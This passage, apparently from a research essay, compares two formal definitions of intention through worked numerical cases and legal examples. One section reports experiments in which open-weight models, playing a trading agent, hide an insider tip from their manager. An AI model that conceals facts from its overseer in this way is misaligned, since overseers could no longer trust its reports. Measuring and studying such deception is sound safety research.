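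In both cases, the extra sentence did more than guarantee an outcome. A useful control would have the user say they do *not* know how to make C-4. If GPT-4 refused that request too, we could infer that it was reacting to the name of the explosive. The change from translating to refusing is also suspicious, because if GPT-4 wanted the user to know how to make C-4 and found out that they already did, it would have no reason to translate the text but no reason to object to translating it either.

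### Does a model conceal information in order to mislead?

In September 2026, Shkolnikov published more careful experiments on two open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Ward and colleagues had compared written responses and treated a difference in meaning as a change of policy. Shkolnikov shows that this can mislead, because language models usually pick their words partly at random and so sometimes give a less likely answer over a more likely one. In a separate test with questions about an equipment log, about one in five sampled answers was false in the cases where the sampling method could produce a false answer at all. For the main experiments, Shkolnikov therefore measured the probabilities the models assigned to a truthful and a deceptive answer before either was sampled.

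In the main experiment, the model plays Alpha, an automated trading system. Alpha has received a confidential tip about a merger, and the trading log shows a profitable trade in the company's shares. Amy, Alpha's manager, then asks whether it had inside information. In one version of the prompt, Amy knows only what Alpha reports. In the other, she has already seen the tip and knows that Alpha received it. According to the prompt, the report will not affect the profits.

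The models gave more weight to concealing the tip when Amy didn't already know about it. The difference was 33 percentage points for Gemma and 13 for Qwen. But it depended heavily on the wording of the question:

| Model | Concealing means answering "no" | Concealing means answering "yes" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 59 points | 8 points | 33 points |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 25 points | 1 point | 13 points |

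This is close to a removal test. If Amy already knows about the tip, concealing it cannot keep her ignorant, and the models became less inclined to conceal it. The result concerns the strength of a preference rather than a switch between policies, so it best fits Kamm's "some reason" version of the test.

There are two reasons to be cautious about concluding that Qwen intended to keep Amy ignorant. If it did, whether she already knows about the tip should affect its answer both when keeping her ignorant takes a "yes" and when it takes a "no", but the effect almost disappears when it takes a "yes". The prompt in which Amy knows about the tip also repeats that Alpha received it before the merger was public. This repetition alone may make the truthful answer more likely, much as the mention of C-4 may have changed GPT-4's response.

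A follow-up experiment came closer to a guarantee test. In some versions, Amy had no other record of where the trade came from and would not read the report, so she would remain ignorant whatever Alpha wrote. Shkolnikov also added neutral sentences of a similar form as controls. But the first run failed its checks that the models understood the setup, and in the second, the versions in which Amy had partial knowledge didn't work as intended. So the follow-up didn't establish that the models were responding to what Amy would come to believe.

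Other results suggest that neither model was robustly optimal for the goal in its prompt. Telling Alpha to maximise returns made both models more inclined to conceal the tip, even when concealing it would forfeit the profits. An agent pursuing profit should have become *less* inclined to conceal it in that case. For questions where concealing meant answering "no", the increase was 12 points for Gemma and 9 for Qwen when concealment protected the profits, and 3 and 4 points respectively when it forfeited them. However, the models often failed questions about which answer would cost money, so they may not have understood the incentive.

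Shkolnikov also compared giving the models a goal with telling them how to achieve it. One prompt told Alpha to protect its profits and explained that disclosing the tip would forfeit them. Another added an instruction to describe the trade as the result of public analysis. This instruction increased the preference for concealment by 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen. An agent that cared only about the stated goal would have worked out the tactic by itself, so we can't infer a model's utilities from the goal in its prompt. The increase doesn't show that the models were irrational, because a model that also values honesty somewhat might hold back until told to conceal the tip.

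### What ordinary behaviour leaves open

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, show that observing an agent in its usual environment is often not enough to infer how it would respond to a guarantee, even if the agent maximises expected utility and has correct beliefs about the effects of its decisions there.

They give the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. Blood pressure also affects whether a patient recovers. The AI knows how often each treatment works, but we don't know how it thinks blood pressure affects recovery. Two different causal models fit the same data. If every patient now takes a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at the healthy level, the two models disagree about which treatment is better:

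| Treatment | Usual recovery rate | Rate with blood pressure fixed, by one model | Rate with blood pressure fixed, by the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 20% | 80% |
| B | 60% | 80% | 40% |

The AI will give treatment B to its usual patients whichever model it uses. With blood pressure fixed, it will give B under one model and A under the other, and we can't tell from its past choices which model it uses. We can infer from the data only that, with blood pressure fixed, the AI believes B's recovery rate is somewhere between 40 points lower than A's and 80 points higher.

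A test for behavioural intention also depends on what an agent would do after someone fixes a variable. We generally can't predict this from ordinary behaviour, so we have to carry out the intervention. Bellot and colleagues prove that data from several environments make the agent's choices easier to predict, and give conditions under which we can rule some choices out. But if the agent knows only that something about a variable has changed, and we don't know what it takes the change to be, we can't rule out any choice. Ward and colleagues cite an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt that we can infer a correct causal model of the environment from a robust agent's behaviour. This is consistent with Bellot and colleagues' result because the theorem assumes we know how the agent behaves under a wide range of interventions, as we would if we had its complete policy oracle.

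Some of an agent's beliefs can't be inferred even from a good record of its decisions and their results. Bellot and colleagues say that an AI intends to be fair if, according to its own causal model, its decisions would have the same value if the people they affect had belonged to a different group. They prove that any such record is compatible both with perfect fairness in this sense and with a large difference between groups.

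These results assume that we can observe the agent's utility. If the medical AI has learned to pursue something other than recovery, we can infer nothing about its choices in a new environment unless we know how its goal relates to recovery. If we know that its goal is met in at least 90% of the cases where a patient recovers, we can infer a little. With blood pressure fixed, the AI may believe that treatment B serves its goal up to 64 percentage points less often than treatment A, compared with 40 points when recovery itself is the goal.

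## When chance decides which outcome follows

When an action has several possible results, the agent chooses the action but not the result. Someone who buys a lottery ticket may win the jackpot, a smaller prize or nothing. Under the 2018 definition, the agent intends the best result the action could have. Under the 2024 definition, the agent intends the results that would make an alternative good enough if we guaranteed them in the right settings. We can compare the two by applying the published definitions to a few cases with invented figures.

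### An operation that will probably fail

Suppose an operation has a 30% chance of curing a patient who is otherwise certain to die. The doctor values a cure at 100 and the operation itself at −5, so operating has an expected value of 0.3 × 100 − 5 = 25 and not operating has a value of 0.

Guaranteeing the results of surgery without the operation would be worth 30, which is more than 25. Both definitions therefore count the cure as intended and the death as unintended, as they did when the operation had a 70% chance of success.

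The low chance of success doesn't affect whether the cure is intended. If the chance of a cure is p, operating is worth 100p − 5, and guaranteeing its results without operating is worth 100p, which is always more. Both definitions therefore count the cure as intended whenever the operation is worth attempting, which here requires p to be above 5%.

### A lottery with two prizes

The definitions disagree when an action has more than one good result. Suppose a lottery ticket has a 1% chance of winning 1,000 and a 10% chance of winning 50. The jackpot adds 10 to the ticket's expected value and the second prize adds 5, so buying the ticket is worth 15 minus its price, and not buying it is worth 0.

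If the amount won is a single variable, the 2018 definition always picks the jackpot alone. Guaranteeing whatever the ticket would have won is worth 15, so the buyer intends to affect the amount, and the best possible amount is 1,000. Under the 2024 definition, the answer depends on the price:

| Price | Value of buying | Jackpot guaranteed | Second prize guaranteed | Both guaranteed | Intended prizes (2024) |
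|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13 | 10 | 5 | 15 | Both |
| 6 | 9 | 10 | 5 | 15 | Jackpot |
| 12 | 3 | 10 | 5 | 15 | Both |

At a price of 2, the buyer stays home only if both prizes are guaranteed. At a price of 6, guaranteeing the jackpot is enough, but guaranteeing only the second prize is not. At a price of 12, guaranteeing either prize is enough, so each forms a minimal set by itself.

It makes sense that the second prize counts as unintended only at the middle price. At a price of 6, the buyer would pay for the chance at the jackpot alone but not for the chance at the second prize alone, so the second prize is a bonus, like Bob's slight pleasure at seeing Alice's car burn. At a price of 2, either chance would be worth paying for by itself, while at 12 the buyer needs both chances to justify the purchase.

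The 2018 definition does worse if the jackpot is very unlikely. Suppose its chance is one in a million and the ticket costs 2. The jackpot then contributes only 0.001 of the ticket's total value of 3.001. The buyer would pay 2 for the second prize alone, but not for the jackpot alone. The 2024 definition therefore counts only the second prize as intended, while the 2018 definition still counts only the jackpot.

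Ward and colleagues object that the 2018 definition can miss the outcomes that were the agent's reason for acting if something better was possible. In their example, the agent cannot influence the best outcome, but the problem also arises in the lottery, where buying a ticket is the only way to win any of the prizes.

The best way to defend the 2018 definition is to give each prize its own variable, recording whether the buyer wins it. The definition then agrees with the 2024 one at all three prices and when the jackpot has a one-in-a-million chance. The drawback is that the modeller has to decide in advance which results to separate.

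### Dividing chance into smaller pieces

The 2024 definition has a different weakness. Its results depend on how finely the model divides up chance. Suppose the ticket costs 6, so that buying it is worth 9, and the model now records which of ten equally likely numbers wins the jackpot. Each number has a 0.1% chance and adds 1 to the expected value. If we guarantee the second prize, and the jackpot for only four of the ten numbers, staying at home is worth 5 + 4 = 9. This matches the value of buying the ticket, and removing any of these guarantees would make staying at home worth less. The second prize therefore belongs to a minimal set and counts as intended, although the price, the prizes and the odds are the same as before.

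The extra detail can be unrelated to the lottery. If we add a ten-sided die that someone rolls in another room, the jackpot setting splits into ten. The second prize's setting also splits, but guaranteeing all ten of its parts still adds 5, so we can build the same minimal set.

Small bonuses can also start to count as intended. For the shopper who went out for milk and got a raffle ticket, the milk was worth 3, the ticket added 0.1 and the whole trip was worth 2.1. If the model includes which of 1,000 raffle tickets wins, we can choose to guarantee the milk in just 667 of the settings, which adds 2.001. Also guaranteeing the raffle win brings the total to 2.101, just over the required 2.1. Without the win or any one of the 667 settings, the total would fall below 2.1, so the shopper now counts as intentionally causing the raffle win.

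One could avoid this by reading the third condition of the 2024 definition more strictly, so that a set of variables is not minimal if fewer variables would be enough with *some* choice of settings. The milk would be enough by itself if we guaranteed it in more settings, so the minimal set would not include the raffle. But this does not help with the lottery as long as both prizes are values of the same variable.

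Dividing chance unevenly can have the opposite effect. Suppose the operation's 30% chance of success combines a 29% chance that it works and the patient has a common blood type with a 1% chance that it works and the patient has a rare one. Guaranteeing the cure for the common blood type adds 29, more than the 25 needed. So curing a patient with the rare type does not count as intended, even though the doctor doesn't know the blood type and operates for the same reason either way.

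A simple repair is to treat two settings as one if the chosen policy and the alternative each have the same results in both settings, as far as the agent cares. The ten jackpot numbers then count as one setting, as do the two blood types, and the raffle is again excluded. The repair still separates settings in which an outcome would have happened anyway from those in which the agent made a difference, as Ward and colleagues' spy example requires. The 2018 definition does not need this repair, because it fixes each variable in every setting at once.

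### A salary with a compulsory bet

Fixing a variable in every setting has another advantage. Suppose a trader is offered a job with a salary worth 5, but taking it means also accepting a coin toss in which she either gains 10 or loses 12. The toss has an expected value of −1, so accepting the job is worth 4 and refusing it is worth 0.

If she refuses but we guarantee the salary, she gets 5, so both definitions count the salary as intended. They disagree about the toss:

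- **Result of the toss fixed in every setting.** Refusing is worth 5 − 6 = −1, which is less than 4. Adding the toss to the salary doesn't produce a minimal set either, because the salary is enough alone. Under the 2018 definition, she does not intend to affect the toss.
- **Result fixed only where she wins.** Refusing is worth 5, which is more than 4. Under the 2024 definition, she intentionally causes the win.

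The 2018 definition gives the better answer. If the employer offered to cancel the toss, the trader would agree, since the job would then be worth 5 instead of 4. Someone who took the job in order to win the toss would not want to cancel it. As with the farmer's wet years, the 2024 definition gives the wrong answer because it lets us guarantee the good outcome of a gamble without also guaranteeing the bad one.

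The chance of winning is a reason to accept, even though the chance of losing is a stronger reason to refuse, and this explains why she would be pleased to win. A defender of the 2024 definition could point to this, but it doesn't show that she accepted for the sake of winning, because she can't get the chance of winning without the chance of losing, and together they make the job less attractive.

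A better reply is to amend the definition so that an agent intentionally causes an outcome only if it also intends to affect the outcome's variable in the 2018 sense. Ward and colleagues describe intending to affect a variable as a less precise version of their own relation, but the trader example shows that it also adds something, because it takes the whole gamble into account. If losing the toss cost only 9, the toss would be worth taking by itself, so she would intend to affect it. The amended definition would then count her win as intended, which it does not do in the original case.

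Ashton defines direct intent without using utilities. An agent directly intends a foreseeable result of a freely chosen action if the agent aims at that result, or if some other action was less likely to cause it. The second condition works for the surgery, because not operating would make death more likely. But it implies that the trader intends both to win and to lose, since refusing the job would have ruled out both. Ashton defends the condition as reflecting how courts infer a person's aim from their conduct. That inference is reasonable when someone fires a loaded gun at another person's head, but it fails when an action has both good and bad possible results.

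### Hoping and intending

The two definitions can agree on a verdict that sounds wrong. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner concede that it is strange to say that someone who buys a lottery ticket intends to win $5,000,000, or that a doctor intends to cure a patient who has a 30% chance of complete remission. They think that "hopes" is the better word in both cases, and that their definition fits "intends" best when the action's result is certain or nearly certain.

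They add that if we are describing hopes, it may make sense to count all reasonably good outcomes and not just the best one. The person with the lottery ticket might be happy with any prize over $10,000, and the doctor with a remission of ten years. This would solve the problem of the second prize, and the result would not change if we divided chance more finely. It would also exclude the trader's win, if we still required her to intend to affect the toss.

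The difficulty is deciding which results are reasonably good. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner do not give a rule, but a natural one is to count any result that leaves the agent better off than the alternative would have. In the lottery with a ticket price of 6, a prize of 50 then counts, but a consolation prize of 2 does not, because its winner still loses 4. Adding this rule probably gives the best version of the 2018 definition for actions with uncertain results.

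Ashton's legal sources, however, give a reason to keep the word "intends". If a low chance of success were a defence, people could attempt long-shot crimes with impunity. So the long-range assassin who hits the target intended the death, however unlikely it was. Ashton also differs from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner on the lottery. It would be strange to say that someone intends to win without buying a ticket, which implies that someone with a ticket can intend to win.

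On this view, a person who intends a result, unlike one who only hopes for it, acts to bring it about. A football fan can hope that their team will win, but cannot intend it unless they believe they can do something to affect the match. Saying only that the assassin "hopes" to kill would not distinguish the assassin from someone at home who wishes the victim dead. Ashton quotes the Law Commission's 1989 draft criminal code, which draws a similar line. Under the code, a person who merely hopes that a circumstance exists can count as acting intentionally with respect to it, but for a result, the person must act in order to bring it about or know that it will happen in the ordinary course of events.

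The law considers how likely a side effect is if the plan succeeds, even when the plan will probably fail. Ashton considers a version of the aircraft bombing in which the bomb is unreliable and will probably not go off, so the passengers will probably survive. But if it does go off, they will almost certainly die, so Ashton concludes that the bomber obliquely intends their deaths.

Philosophers have also asked whether people can intend what they don't expect to achieve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses Paul Grice's observation that it is odd to say "I intend to do it, but I might not". Some explain the oddness by arguing that intending to do something involves believing that one will do it. Donald Davidson challenged this view with the example of a man trying to make ten carbon copies as he writes. The man doesn't know whether he is succeeding, but if he is, he may be making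 the copies intentionally.

If the answer is that the man intends only to *try* to make ten copies, then someone who tries and fails has done everything they intended. A doctor who tried but failed to save a patient would have fully carried out their intention, which is surely wrong.

Grice's observation is less of a problem for the formal definitions, because they concern the intention with which someone acts. "I intend to win the lottery" sounds odd because it suggests that the speaker expects to win. But we can naturally say that someone bought a ticket in order to win, or that a doctor operated in order to cure a patient with poor odds.

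The two lottery prizes raise another difficulty because a single ticket cannot win both. Michael Bratman argues that it can be sensible to attempt two things while knowing that at most one attempt can succeed. Intending to achieve both would be irrational, so he says the agent intends only to try. The 2024 definition avoids the conflict differently, because at a price of 2 the buyer intentionally causes the jackpot in one setting and the second prize in another.

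### How people judge lucky outcomes

People's judgments change somewhat with the odds, as they would if "intends" gave way to "hopes" below some level of probability, but the odds can't be the whole explanation. In *The Butler problem revisited*, Nadelhoffer (2004) gave undergraduates several stories in which a man called Brown has a one in six chance of success and succeeds, either by throwing a die or by firing a revolver with one bullet in its six chambers.

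| Story | Did Brown intentionally... | Yes |
|---|---|---|
| Game of dice | roll a six? | 10% |
| Game of dice | win the game? | 62.5% |
| Shooting at a paper target | hit the bull's-eye? | 75% |
| A six sets off a bomb that kills Smith | roll a six? | 55% |
| A six sets off a bomb that kills Smith | kill Smith? | 87.5% |
| Shooting at Smith | kill Smith? | 92.5% |

No probability cut-off could explain these answers, because the probability is the same in every case. People were more willing to call an outcome intentional if it was Brown's goal rather than his means, and if it was immoral. Nadelhoffer also checked whether participants assumed that anyone who deserves blame must have acted intentionally. A further group read about a drunk driver who killed a family. They blamed him heavily, but 92% said he had not killed the family intentionally. When they then read the story about the die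 and the bomb, 47.5% still said Brown had rolled the six intentionally.

In *Luck and intentional action*, Quillien explains such judgments by how strongly the agent's desire seems to have caused the outcome. If a novice hits a target by luck, we can easily imagine the same desire leading to a miss, so the desire seems like a weak cause. In Quillien's experiments, when people denied that someone had brought about a lucky outcome intentionally, they also tended to deny that it happened because the person wanted it.

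These studies are about acting intentionally, so they don't directly test definitions of the intention with which someone acts. Other results that Quillien reviews show how much the two can differ. In one study, a skilled bowler believes the pins are made of stone and that he has almost no chance of knocking them down. They are actually ordinary wooden pins, he knocks them down easily, and most people say he did so intentionally. In another, a girl believes a machine contains mostly tasty gumballs. It contains mostly nasty ones, but she happens to get a tasty one, and most people deny that she got it intentionally. These judgments follow the real odds, whereas both formal definitions use the odds the agent believes in. This mismatch is a stronger objection to the name "intentionally cause" than to the definition itself.

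Means are a harder case. In Quillien's story, Joan wants to kill Bill and pulls a lever that opens one of ten boxes at random. Only box eight contains poison, and it opens and Bill dies. People tend to say that Joan killed Bill intentionally but did not open box eight intentionally. Quillien's explanation is that if Joan had wanted to open box three instead, she would have pulled the same lever, and box eight might still have opened.

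Both formal definitions count the opening of box eight as intended. If the box opened anyway in exactly the settings where the lever would have opened it, Bill would die in those settings without Joan's help, and she would have no reason to pull the lever. This seems to describe her purpose correctly, because she pulled the lever hoping to release the poison, and opening box eight was the only way to release it.

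## When the agent controls the outcome only in some circumstances

A video recommender can keep a bored user watching by choosing the right content, but if the user has fallen asleep with the app running, the content makes no difference. Ward and colleagues use this example to object that, under the 2018 definition, an agent can count as intending an outcome it cannot influence, and the outcome that was its reason for acting may not count as intended.

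Both objections are about the last step of the definition, which picks the best value that a variable could take.

### A recommender whose users fall asleep

In the example, users are equally likely to prefer comedy or drama. They watch anything that matches their preference, and they all watch addictive content. If a user falls asleep with the app on, the recommender automatically gets a high reward.

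Suppose a user falls asleep with probability 0.2, which is worth 2 to the recommender, and an awake user who watches is worth 1. The recommender shows everyone addictive content, and the alternative is to show everyone comedy. (It could also match each user's taste, but this would score the same as addictive content, and the tie would mean that it intended nothing.)

| User | Probability | Addictive content | Comedy only |
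|---|---|---|---|
| Asleep with the app on | 0.2 | 2 | 2 |
| Awake, prefers comedy | 0.4 | 1 | 1 |
| Awake, prefers drama | 0.4 | 1 | 0 |
| Expected utility | | 1.2 | 0.8 |

Suppose a single variable records whether the user is watching while asleep, watching while awake or not watching. If we fix this variable in every setting to the value it would take under addictive content, showing comedy is also worth 1.2, so the recommender intends to affect the variable. The best value is "watching while asleep", so under the 2018 definition the recommender intends to bring about that value. But it can't make anyone fall asleep. It chose addictive content to keep awake users watching, and the definition doesn't count that outcome as intended.

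Under the 2024 definition, guaranteeing the result helps only in the third row, where it adds 0.4 to the value of showing comedy. This equals the advantage of addictive content. The recommender therefore intentionally causes awake users who prefer drama to watch, but not the others, because they would have watched anyway.

A defender of the 2018 definition can answer both objections by giving the model separate variables for whether the user is asleep and whether the user watches. The recommender has no influence over whether the user is asleep, so fixing that variable changes nothing, and the recommender does not intend to affect it. Fixing the variable for watching raises the value of showing comedy to 1.2, and watching is better than not watching, so the recommender intends the user to watch. Ward and colleagues already separate the two in their own model, where the outcome variable records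 only whether the user watches.

Adding a variable for whatever the agent can't control isn't always enough. Suppose a drug gives some patients a ten-year remission but never cures anyone, while a few patients are cured without treatment. If one variable records whether a patient is cured, in remission or dead, its best value is "cured", so a doctor who prescribes the drug counts as intending a cure. Adding a variable for whether the patient would be cured without treatment doesn't change this. We need a separate variable for each result, as with the lottery prizes. The doctor then counts as intending the remission but not the cure.

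The 2018 definition therefore gives the right answer for the recommender only if the modeller separates the results, while the 2024 definition does so with either set of variables.

### A patient who might have recovered anyway

Even when the variables are well chosen, the definitions can give different answers. Suppose a doctor operates on a patient who has a 20% chance of recovering with or without surgery, a 30% chance of recovering only with surgery, and a 50% chance of dying either way. The doctor can't tell which case applies. If recovery is worth 10 and the operation −1, the expected value is 4 with the operation and 2 without it.

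If the doctor does not operate but we guarantee the results of surgery in every setting, the expected value is 5, more than the 4 from operating. The doctor therefore intends to bring about recovery under the 2018 definition. Under the 2024 definition, guaranteeing recovery helps only for patients who need the surgery. This adds 3 to the expected value, more than the 2 that operating adds, so the doctor intentionally causes recovery only in those settings.

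| Patient | Probability | Doctor intends recovery (2018) | Doctor intentionally causes recovery (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovers regardless | 0.2 | Yes | No |
| Recovers only with surgery | 0.3 | Yes | Yes |
| Dies either way | 0.5 | Yes | No |

These answers are compatible because the 2018 definition identifies what the doctor aims at, while the 2024 definition identifies the settings in which the doctor intentionally causes that result. The aim is the same for every patient because the doctor operates on all of them for the same reason. If we know only that a patient recovered after the operation, there is a 60% chance that the doctor intentionally caused the recovery. We usually can't find out whether the doctor did so for a particular patient, since we don't see what would have happened without surgery.

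### Combining intention with actual causation

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner can also say when an agent intentionally causes an outcome, by combining intention with actual causation. They keep the two separate because intention depends on what the agent believes and wants before acting, whereas causation depends on what actually happens. They cite experiments by the psychologist Fiery Cushman, in which people judged how wrong an action was largely by the agent's mental state, but also considered what the agent had caused when judging whether to punish the agent.

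On this approach, the doctor intentionally causes recovery if the doctor intends it and the operation is an actual cause of it. This matches the last column of the table if the model contains only the operation, the type of patient and the result.

The approaches disagree when the action causes an outcome that something else would otherwise have caused. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (Beckers, 2023) describes two assassins who shoot at the same victim. The first assassin's bullet arrives slightly earlier and kills the victim, who collapses, so the second bullet misses. If the first assassin hadn't fired, the second would have killed the victim.

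Suppose the first assassin thinks there is a 50% chance that the second will fire. The death is worth 10 to the first assassin and firing is worth −1, so firing has an expected value of 9 and not firing has an expected value of 5. If the death were guaranteed, not firing would be worth 10, so the first assassin intends the death under the 2018 definition. The shot is also an actual cause of the death, because the victim lives if we remove the first shot while holding fixed that the second bullet misses.

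Under the 2024 definition, guaranteeing the death gains nothing in the settings where the second assassin fires, because the victim would die anyway. The first assassin therefore does not intentionally cause the death in those settings, despite firing the fatal bullet on purpose. This is hard to accept, but it is consistent with Ward and colleagues' theorem, which establishes only that an agent actually causes whatever it intentionally causes. An agent can still intend and actually cause an outcome without intentionally causing it in their sense, as the first assassin does.

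The same problem can arise when a surgeon removes a tumour that would have disappeared by itself a month later. If the model includes how the tumour disappears, the operation is an actual cause of the recovery, even though the patient would have recovered without it.

However, the older approach depends on a good definition of actual causation, and Beckers argues that under Halpern and Pearl's definition, some things count as causes when they are not. In one example (names added), Ann loads Ben's gun, convinced that he will shoot a prisoner. Ben doesn't pull the trigger, so Carl, who fires only if Ben doesn't, shoots the prisoner instead. Under this definition, Ann's loading the gun and Ben's not pulling the trigger are together an actual cause of the death, because if Ann had not loaded the gun and Ben had pulled the trigger, Carl would not have fired and the prisoner would have lived. Neither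 change alone would have saved the prisoner, so both are parts of the cause.

If Ann wanted the prisoner dead, the combined approach implies that she intentionally caused the death, even though nobody fired the gun she loaded. The 2024 definition correctly implies that she did not, because when Ben doesn't shoot, the prisoner dies whether or not Ann loaded the gun.

We could try to avoid this by requiring the agent's action to be an actual cause by itself. But if two assassins' bullets hit the victim's heart at the same moment, each shot is only part of an actual cause, so neither assassin would count as having caused the death. Beckers instead proposes a definition based on chains of causes. Each step in the chain must be a necessary part of some set of conditions that guarantees the next step, and the alternative action must not lead to the outcome along the same chain or part of it. Both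 shots then count as causes, but loading the unused gun does not. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say that other counterfactual definitions of causation could replace the one they use without affecting their other definitions, so they could adopt this one.

### Two drugs and an unrecorded cost

The 2018 definition can also imply that there is no intention when there obviously is one. Suppose drug A cures 60% of patients and drug B cures the other 40%, but the doctor can't tell which patients are which. A cure is worth 10, and drug B costs 1 more than drug A. Drug A is therefore worth 6 and drug B is worth 4 − 1 = 3, so the doctor prescribes drug A.

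Suppose the model has a variable for whether the patient is cured but none for the cost, which affects only the doctor's utility. We can then ask what drug B would be worth if we guaranteed drug A's results:

- **In every setting.** Drug B cures exactly the patients drug A would have cured, and is worth 6 − 1 = 5. This is less than 6, so the doctor does not intend to affect whether the patient is cured under the 2018 definition.
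- **Only where drug A works.** Drug B cures those patients as well as its own 40%, and is worth 10 − 1 = 9. This is more than 6, so the doctor intentionally causes the cure in those settings under the 2024 definition.

The example of the two drugs shows that the converse of Ward and colleagues' proposition is false, because an agent can intentionally cause a variable's outcome without intending to affect the variable. The 2024 definition gives the better answer here, since a doctor who prescribes the more effective drug surely intends to cure the patient. The trader's compulsory coin toss was also a counterexample, but the 2018 definition gave the better answer in that case.

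Under the 2018 definition, the cure would not count as intended if drug B cost even a penny more, because guaranteeing drug A's results would leave drug B slightly worse. Under the 2024 definition, the cure can still count as intended if the extra cost is small enough. But if drug B cost 5 more, guaranteeing a cure where drug A works would make drug B worth only 10 − 5 = 5, and the cure would not count as intended under either definition.

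The solution is to make the extra cost a variable too:

| Guaranteed while prescribing drug B | Value |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 |
| Drug A's results in every setting | 5 |
| Drug A's lower cost | 4 |
| Both | 6 |

Drug B is as good as drug A only if both outcomes are guaranteed, so the two variables form a minimal set. Under the 2018 definition, the doctor now intends both to cure the patient and to avoid the extra cost. This makes sense because either advantage would be enough reason to choose drug A if the drugs were otherwise the same. But the result depends on accepting ties, so there would still be no intention under the conference version of the definition.

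More generally, if the model has a variable for everything that affects the agent's utility, guaranteeing all of the action's effects makes any alternative exactly as good as the action. Some minimal set must then exist, provided that the action was originally better than the alternatives. The 2018 definition can therefore miss every intended outcome only if the model omits something that affects utility or the options tie.

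The definitions can still disagree after we add the cost. If we treat all the patients cured by drug A as one setting, guaranteeing their cures is enough by itself under the 2024 definition, so the doctor does not intend the saving. Under the 2018 definition the doctor does intend it, which is the better answer because the doctor would choose drug A for its lower cost if both drugs cured the same patients. The 2024 definition misses this because it compares drug A with a version of drug B that cures everyone, just as it compared the farmer's new crop with an impossible combination of harvests.

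### Failed attempts

The 2018 definition gives the same answer whether or not an attempt succeeds, and Ashton points out that this fits a legal system that punishes failed attempts. The 2024 definition does so only if we ask whether the agent intentionally causes the outcome in any setting, as we did for the long-range assassin.

Ward and colleagues say that under their definition, intent doesn't depend on success, because intent depends on the agent's model and not on reality. This argument covers failures that the agent did not think possible, but not failures that it knew might happen.

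Two of Ashton's legal examples show the difference. In the first, someone plans to set off a bomb with explosives bought from undercover police, but the explosives are fake. The UK's Criminal Attempts Act 1981 covers impossible crimes like this. If the bomber is certain that the bomb will work and kill people, then the bomber intentionally causes the deaths in their own model under the 2024 definition, even though nothing explodes. In the second, a short-sighted assassin shoots at a victim and misses. If the assassin knew this might happen, their model includes a setting in which the shot misses, and they do not intentionally cause a death in that setting.

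So if we look only at what each person expected in the actual setting, the bomber, who had no chance of success, counts as intentionally causing deaths, while the assassin, who might easily have succeeded, does not. This is a bad test of who intended to kill. Asking about any setting, rather than only the actual one, gives the right answer for both.

With this change, the 2024 definition can identify both what an agent aims at and when the agent intentionally achieves that aim, without a separate definition of actual causation. But the definition still implies that the trader aims to win the coin toss, and that the faster assassin does not intentionally cause the death when the other assassin also fires.

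Ashton gives a reason to distinguish intending an outcome from intentionally causing it. The same definition of intent should apply whether or not the result occurs, because a court should not decide that someone intended a result if they did not intend it when they acted. Moral responsibility, however, concerns a result that did occur. Intentionally causing an outcome is closer to responsibility in this respect, since two doctors can make the same decision for the same reason and only one of them may intentionally cause a recovery.

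Neither definition determines when an attempt begins. In another of Ashton's examples, police catch a slow assassin who is aiming a loaded gun but has not yet fired. Under the 2018 definition, we can calculate what the assassin would intend by firing. If we apply the 2024 definition to the whole policy of aiming and then firing, the assassin intentionally causes a death in settings where nobody intervenes and the shot hits. But both calculations would give the same results if the assassin were still at home choosing a gun. The 1981 Act requires an act that is "more than merely preparatory", so a court must also decide how far the assassin had got.

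## How the alternatives and variables in the model change the verdict

Two people can agree about what an agent did, believed and wanted, but disagree about what it intended if they compare its action with different alternatives or describe the action's effects with different variables. Under both the 2018 and the 2024 definitions, the modeller chooses the alternatives and variables.

### A philanthropist, a rescuer and two jobs

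Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe Daniel, a philanthropist who cares equally about schools and health clinics. Programme 1 would support five schools and four clinics, and programme 2 would support two schools and five clinics. Each school or clinic is worth 1 to him, and running either programme costs 1. Programme 1 is therefore worth 8, programme 2 is worth 6 and doing nothing is worth 0, so he chooses programme 1.

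The table gives the value of each alternative if we guarantee some of the results of programme 1.

| Guaranteed | Programme 2 | Doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 0 |
| Five schools | 9 | 5 |
| Four clinics | 5 | 4 |
| Both | 8 | 9 |

If we compare programme 1 only with doing nothing, Daniel intends to support both schools and clinics, because doing nothing is worth at least 8 only if both are guaranteed. If we compare it with every other option, guaranteeing the schools is enough to make an alternative worth at least 8, because programme 2 is then worth 9. The schools form a minimal set by themselves, and no minimal set contains the clinics, so Daniel intends to support only the schools. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner consider this the wrong answer.

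Adding an option removed one of Daniel's intentions, but it can also create one. In another example, an agent can save George, save both Tom and Jim but ruin his new shoes, or do nothing. He values each life saved at 10, ruining the shoes at −10.5 and the trouble of any rescue at −1. Saving George therefore has a total value of 9, saving Tom and Jim 8.5 and doing nothing 0, so he saves George.

If the alternative is doing nothing, the agent intends to save George but not to protect his own shoes, since they would have been fine anyway. If the alternative is saving Tom and Jim, he intends both. Saving Tom and Jim would give him a utility of 19 if his shoes survived, and 18.5 if George also survived but the shoes were ruined. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner prefer the second answer, because the shoes are the reason he saved one person instead of two.

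In their third example, an agent chooses between two jobs that both pay $1,000. The first would impress his girlfriend and the second would please his parents. He values the money at 5, impressing his girlfriend at 3, pleasing his parents at 2 and the work at −1, so he takes the first job, which totals 7, over the second, which totals 6. If the alternative is having no job, he intends both to earn the money and to impress his girlfriend. If the alternative is the second job, he intends only to impress his girlfriend, because he would have earned the money anyway.

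| Agent | Compared with doing nothing | Compared with the rival option | Compared with both at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropist | Schools and clinics | Schools | Schools |
| Rescuer | George's survival | George's survival, undamaged shoes | George's survival, undamaged shoes |
| Job seeker | Money, impressing girlfriend | Impressing girlfriend | Impressing girlfriend |

### Is the choice of alternatives ad hoc?

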